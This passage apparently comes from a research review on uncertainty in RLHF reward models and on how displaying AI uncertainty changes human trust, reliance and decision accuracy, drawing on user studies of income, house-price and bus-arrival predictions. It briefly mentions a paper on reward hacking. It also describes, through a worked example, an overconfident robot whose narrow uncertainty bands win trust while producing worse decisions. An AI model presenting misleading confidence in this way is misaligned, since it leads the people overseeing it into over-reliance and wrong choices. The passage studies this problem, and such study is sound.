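In the first row, A is better on both attributes by the same amount, so the weights hardly matter. In the second row, A is more correct but less clear, and the uncertain weight doubles the standard deviation. Under a normal approximation, the chance that B really has the higher total rises from about 2 to 14 per cent. More precise attribute scores would help little, because the weight alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.24. An auditor who saw intervals only on the attribute scores would consider the two comparisons equally certain.

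An ensemble of weighting networks could estimate this uncertainty with little compute. Wang and colleagues trained their weighting network on a single graphics card and left the rest of the reward model unchanged. Another precaution is to train language models to cope with the wrong weights. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained them on mixtures of ArmoRM attributes, then tested them on five attributes, three of which were not used in training.

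Some of the doubt about weights comes from how attributes are measured. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined whether people who called an attribute important also gave higher ratings where that attribute was strong. The researchers found no link when they measured attributes from properties of the text (coefficient 0.00, standard error 0.09), but a clear link when they used other participants' perceptions (0.85, standard error 0.23). A weight near zero can therefore mean that people don't care about an attribute or that the score measures it badly.

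Comparisons alone may not be enough to identify the attributes. The method in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) recovered three goals in a small grid only up to shifts and rotations, and a rotation mixes the goals. Several sets of attributes and weights can therefore fit the same choices equally well.

### Disagreement among raters and lack of data

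*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures disagreement by the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who prefer answer A. For an even split, the variance is 0.25 whether 10 people vote or 1,000, but the standard error of the share falls from 16 percentage points to 1.6. Collecting more votes therefore gives a more precise estimate of how divided people are without reducing the division.

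Even careful raters may disagree because a prompt is ambiguous or because they hold different values, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out, yet standard RLHF pools their votes into one reward. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), some people also switched their own choice when they saw the same or a similar pair again.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full spread of labels when experts persistently disagree. It calls this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, but it is aleatoric under the definitions used here. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several judgements per comparison to learn a mean reward and its spread. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* predicts a distribution of rewards, which more often has several peaks when raters disagree strongly.

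Unlike URM, *RewardUQ* assumes that each answer has one true reward and that randomness comes only from people's choices, so all its uncertainty about rewards is epistemic. URM lets the reward itself vary, which pulls predicted preferences towards 50 per cent. A fixed reward difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent probability that people prefer the higher-reward answer. If the difference varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 3, the probability falls to 61 per cent. Similar-looking intervals from the two models therefore mean different things.

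The distinction between model uncertainty and human disagreement matters when a filter removes uncertain answers. Removing answers that the reward model can't score reliably protects training from bad scores, but removing answers that people disagree about excludes contested subjects, and more data will not settle whose preferences the language model should follow. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately, through disagreement between networks and disagreement between annotators, but then combines them to adjust the scores that guide the agent's actions.

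### Who sees the uncertainty

*RewardUQ* lists only algorithmic uses of uncertainty, such as penalising or filtering uncertain answers, preparing for the worst plausible reward and choosing which comparisons to send to people. No published study appears to have shown a language reward model's uncertainty to the annotators who supply its labels or to auditors who check it.

Annotators do see other information. The labelling platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) shows them the user's query, the candidate answers, an analysis of the user's intent and reference notes. They score each answer on dimensions such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the answers side by side. In a robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw the exact return of each clip as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred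 the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that researchers know little about how small changes to such interfaces affect people.

The closest evidence comes from image labelling. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), 120 people corrected boxes that a computer had drawn around objects. Those shown the uncertainty in each box's position produced more accurate boxes (p = 0.015) and took 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7 (p = 0.045). But unlike a box's position, a preference can't be checked against a correct answer. If annotators saw the reward model's uncertainty interval before choosing, they might lean towards its prediction, and the model would then learn from labels it had influenced. Auditors could see the intervals without this risk, as long as their verdicts weren't used as training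 data.

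## What people do when AI advice shows its uncertainty

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same reward components with and without uncertainty. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tested reward bars in two studies, with 147 and 50 people, but compared the bars with pictures of what would have followed a different action. The available evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from experiments in which an AI gave one prediction, such as a person's income or the price of a house.

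### Four outcomes that can diverge

These experiments measure four outcomes. The first is whether people read the display correctly, for example whether they can say how likely an event is. The second is trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with ratings. The third is appropriate reliance, which depends on when people follow the advice and when they override it. The fourth is the accuracy of the final decision, which also depends on people's own knowledge.

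Suppose a dispatcher and the delivery robot each choose routes for the same 100 trips. They agree on 60 trips and are right on 50 of those. On the other 40, the robot is right 22 times and the dispatcher 18 times. The robot then starts to show narrow uncertainty bands around its reward estimates, which make it look reliable on every trip.

| | Without bands | With narrow bands |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
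| Followed the robot when it was right | 15 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Followed the robot when it was wrong | 5 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 72 |

The dispatcher trusts the robot more and follows it more often, yet six more decisions are wrong. The dispatcher may have read every uncertainty band correctly, but that didn't help because the bands were too narrow.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between people's confidence in their own answers and their accuracy. Participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, even though their confidence had risen. The published statistics imply a sample of only 27 people.

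### Better-placed reliance without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40. For each case, they made a prediction, saw information from the AI and chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's, gaining 5 cents if it was right and losing 2 if it was wrong. The experiment varied whether people saw the AI's confidence, whether they saw its prediction and whether the AI knew the person's marital status, which made eight groups of nine people. The confidence score was the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar cases.

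People who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction more often (F(1, 64) = 4.64, p = 0.035), mainly when its confidence was above 80 per cent. People who didn't see the scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level, and this difference in pattern was clear (F(4, 256) = 15.8, p < 0.001). The F values imply a partial eta squared (the share of variation an effect explains after setting aside the other effects) of 0.07 for the overall increase and 0.20 for the difference in pattern. Zhang and colleagues call the result trust calibration, but they measured what people did, so it is evidence about reliance.

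Final decisions did not become significantly more accurate. People were right 65 per cent of the time on their own, compared with 75 per cent for the AI, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. People therefore had no better prediction of their own when the AI was unsure, and they usually already agreed with it when it was confident. The clinicians who rejected sepsis advice because of what they could learn at the bedside could have made better use of a warning that the AI was unsure.

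In a second experiment, nine more people saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a confidence score. If the bars for a high income nearly balance the bars for a low one, the prediction is close, so the chart can reveal uncertainty. People did not use it this way, and chose the AI's prediction about as often as people who saw no extra information (p = 0.66), however confident the AI was. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (F(2, 24) = 0.81, p = 0.457). With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the bars in an RDX also nearly cancel when a choice is close, so designers shouldn't assume that readers will infer the uncertainty from them.

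### A small gain in accuracy

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) found a benefit from showing uncertainty in a larger sample. They randomly assigned 445 people to predict incomes, credit risk or students' results. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction and some also saw its uncertainty. Each person made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

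Seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations (t(436) = 9.91, p < 0.0001), and also seeing its uncertainty raised it by about 0.27 more (t(436) = 2.36, p = 0.049). Both effect sizes are estimated from the t statistics. People's confidence in their answers also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty, and they did not take significantly longer. But only 7 of the 148 people who saw it did better than the AI, and the rest would have done at least as well by always following it. Part of the gain from seeing the uncertainty may therefore have come from following the AI more often, rather than choosing better when to follow it.

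Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to check the uncertainty estimates before showing them, which they acknowledge would be impossible in real use. They calculated the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and found scores below about 0.25 when the AI was right and above it when the AI was wrong. This check is also weak, because the formula almost guarantees that pattern. Even an AI that always reported 99 per cent confidence would pass. For example, an AI that gives the true answer a probability of 60 per cent is right and scores 0.16, while one that gives it 40 per cent is wrong and scores 0.36.

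### When extra information gets in the way

*Why not both?* (2025) tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence score. Its abstract reports 120 participants, but its methods section reports 112. Participants predicted salaries with one of four kinds of help, each adding one item to the one before: the AI's prediction, the probability of that prediction, the AI's success rate for each salary group, and charts of the most influential features. Each person judged 16 cases, chosen so that people and the AI were each confident about half of them.

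People who saw only the probability reported relying on the AI 19 per cent more when it was confident than when it was not (d = 0.92, a large difference). The two groups that saw more information, along with the probability, reported relying on the AI almost equally whether or not it was confident. Explanations also slightly reduced people's accuracy when both they and the AI were confident, which the researchers interpret as slight over-reliance. However, the explanations helped people identify which features mattered and predict what the AI would do.

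According to the abstract, uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy, but the group that saw only the prediction improved the most over its own unassisted answers. The study is therefore better evidence about reliance and understanding than about final decisions.

### Formats for the same doubt

After 20 crossings, the side street's safety advantage was 2 points with a standard error of about 1.3, and it had to exceed 1.71 for the side street to be the better route. A display could present this in at least five ways:

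| Format | What the user would see | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Error bar | A line from −0.5 to 4.5 | What the ends of the line mean |
| Range in words | "Between −0.5 and 4.5 points" | Which values in the range are most likely |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots, 8 of them below 1.71 | Little, if the user knows why 1.71 matters |
| Probability | "59 per cent likely to be the better route" | How much better or worse the route could be |
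| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but the side street looks better" | How likely the advice is to be wrong |

A quantile dotplot draws a distribution as equally likely dots, so people can estimate a probability by counting dots instead of judging areas. *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) tested how well people read predicted bus arrival times. Their probability estimates varied about 1.15 times less with dotplots than with smooth density curves.

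People can read a probability correctly and still make a bad decision. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) therefore paid people according to when they chose to catch a bus. With dotplots, the quality of each person's decisions varied with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 points less than without any uncertainty display. Cumulative plots, which show the chance that the bus has arrived by each time, worked nearly as well. Both were better than text, whose effect depended on which probability it reported.

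Marusich and colleagues found no such advantage in a second experiment, with 600 people. Half saw dotplots and half saw a needle on a dial. Half of each group saw a single probability, and the other half saw a distribution. Neither the type of picture (p = 0.69) nor the extra detail (p = 0.60) changed accuracy noticeably. With groups this large, a difference of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely. The two results may differ because the tasks were different. Someone catching a bus needs the whole distribution to weigh a long wait against a missed bus, while someone choosing between two answers only needs to know which is more likely.

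Verbal hedges can affect behaviour too. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, like the one in the title, made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with its answers. A hedge is easy to read, but it can't show whether the chance of error is 20 or 45 per cent.

Outside the laboratory, the effect of an uncertainty format may depend on the outcomes people experience afterwards. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. Different ways of presenting uncertainty did not have uniform effects on trust or reliance. Drivers relied on the tool more when they thought they had earned at least as much as it estimated, even after the analysis controlled for their trust.

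### How error bars mislead

Error bars have no standard meaning. In the charts by Zhang and colleagues, they extend one standard error on either side of the average. Marusich and colleagues draw 95 per cent intervals, which would be about twice as long for the same data. A reader comparing the two papers by eye could easily think one set of results was more precise than it is.

People can also mistake uncertainty about an average for the range of possible outcomes. After 2,000 crossings, the 95 per cent interval for the square's Q-value runs from about 4.8 to 5.4, but each crossing returns either 7.1 or −12.9, both outside that range. A user who read the interval as a forecast for the next crossing would not expect a near-collision.

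People also often misread overlap between two error bars. Suppose two routes have safety values of −5 and −2, each with an independent standard error of 1. Their 95 per cent intervals overlap, but the difference of 3 is more than twice its own standard error of 1.41, so it is probably real. If the values were −5 and −2.8 and the bars showed one standard error, the bars would not overlap, but the difference would be only 1.6 times its standard error.

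Finally, a plain bar makes every value inside it look equally likely and every value outside it look impossible. Under a normal distribution, the centre of a 95 per cent interval is nearly seven times as likely as its ends, and one value in 20 falls outside. Symmetric bars can also include impossible values. The side street has no near-collisions, so its safety advantage can't be negative, but the error bar in the table of formats starts at −0.5.

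### Chance and missing knowledge side by side

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI's price range and could then revise their estimates. Half learned that the range reflected variation in prices, and half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. The measure was the weight of advice:

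weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The AI's estimate is the middle of its range. Suppose a person first says $200,000, the AI's estimate is $300,000, and the person then changes their answer to $250,000. The weight is 0.5 because the person moved halfway to the AI's estimate.

For people whose first estimate was outside the AI's range, the fitted weight fell from 0.87 with the narrowest ranges to 0.57 with the widest when the stated cause was variation in prices, and from 0.86 to 0.42 when it was missing knowledge. The difference between these declines was not significant (p = 0.08). Relying less on wide ranges made sense, because Holstein and colleagues had placed the midpoints of those ranges further from the true prices.

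Another 80 people each estimated 16 prices. One group saw only a range, and the other also saw each kind of uncertainty rated from very low to very high. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings added (p = 0.315). In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the ratings rejected the advice more often when aleatoric uncertainty was high (p = 0.026), and the result for epistemic uncertainty was similar (p = 0.053). When both were very high, the median weight was 0, so people typically ignored the advice.

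People reacted similarly to both kinds of uncertainty, even in the second experiment, where everyone in the analysis had passed tests on both. But the task gave them little reason to react differently, because they couldn't gather more data about a house or watch how its price developed, as a doctor can watch a patient. The results also don't show whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty made people's estimates more accurate, since the main measure was how much they relied on the advice.

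Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2025), in *Layers of Uncertainty*, did find a difference when 240 people predicted health insurance costs. Showing high uncertainty of either kind lowered trust, and aleatoric uncertainty lowered it more. Showing low uncertainty raised trust compared with showing no uncertainty information. An overconfident system could therefore gain trust by displaying its uncertainty, as the delivery robot did with its narrow bands.

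### Assuming that feedback has helped

People also have to judge an agent again after retraining. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people, who corrected an agent's moves in a grid game over five rounds. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. In each round, after the participants made their corrections, the system proposed an updated agent that agreed best with them. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

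A control group received every update automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the board where it had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most. The main measure was how often people chose the agent with the higher average score across 18 boards.

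When the update was harmful, people who saw the most different board chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the feedback board (p = 0.0002). Solomon and colleagues conclude that, without the more revealing comparison, people often assumed their feedback had helped. This assumption was usually right, since 65 per cent of updates in the control group improved the average score, but it was wrong for the harmful updates, which people needed to reject. The feedback board could also mislead people, because an agent can improve there and get worse elsewhere.

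The p-values are probably too small, because the analysis must have treated repeated choices by the same person as independent. In the overall comparison of these two groups, of 73 and 62 people, the Mann-Whitney statistic is 24,771, but it could not exceed 73 × 62 = 4,526 if each person counted once. The gap of 31 percentage points is still large.

A final paid round, in which participants could either play themselves or let their agent play, gave clearer evidence of appropriate reliance. Among those who had seen the most different boards, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006). There was no such difference in the other groups. Overall satisfaction was almost the same with the feedback board (4.98 out of 7) as with the most different board (4.90), but people thought the feedback board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

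The demonstrations showed behaviour rather than uncertainty, and choosing the board with the largest difference required the true reward function. A system that has to learn its reward could only choose the board where its reward model predicts the largest difference. If that model is wrong about lava, the system may never show the board where the updated agent walks into lava.

### Several uncertain components at once

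Some of these findings probably apply to reward components too. People relied less on advice about incomes and house prices when its stated uncertainty was higher, so a wide band around a route's total advantage would probably make them more cautious. Whether their decisions improved would depend on whether they had relevant information that the agent lacked. A separate band for each component might help more than a single confidence score, because it shows where the user's knowledge is needed. For example, if the bands show that the uncertainty is about safety in the square, a dispatcher who knows that the school is closed today can use that to judge the route.

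The lack of difference between formats is less likely to carry over to RDXs, because Marusich and colleagues showed people the uncertainty of one prediction, whereas readers of an RDX must compare several bars and relate them to a total. More intervals also create more chances of error. If 95 per cent intervals are well calibrated and miss independently, readers who treat each one as a guarantee would be wrong about at least one of four in 19 per cent of displays, and at least one of 24 in 71 per cent.

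Cognitive load may prevent people from using the intervals. Reward bars without intervals already increased mental demand in the strategy game. Holstein and colleagues needed four short tutorials to explain two kinds of uncertainty. The median participant took 25.5 minutes, compared with 13.5 in the first experiment, which had four fewer decisions. In *Why not both?*, people stopped adjusting their reported reliance to the AI's confidence when it was shown with other information. *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) lists cognitive load as one of three mechanisms that could determine how such explanations affect reliance.

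Holstein and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that are more encouraging. Padilla and colleagues found that people can process several sources of uncertainty at once. *Understanding Uncertainty* (Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported qualitative evidence that displayed uncertainty can prompt people to reason more analytically instead of relying on rules of thumb. But analytical reasoning takes effort, and a user with 24 bars to check may have little to spare. A simpler display would put one interval on the total and mark only the components whose errors could change the decision, which at the junction would be only safety.
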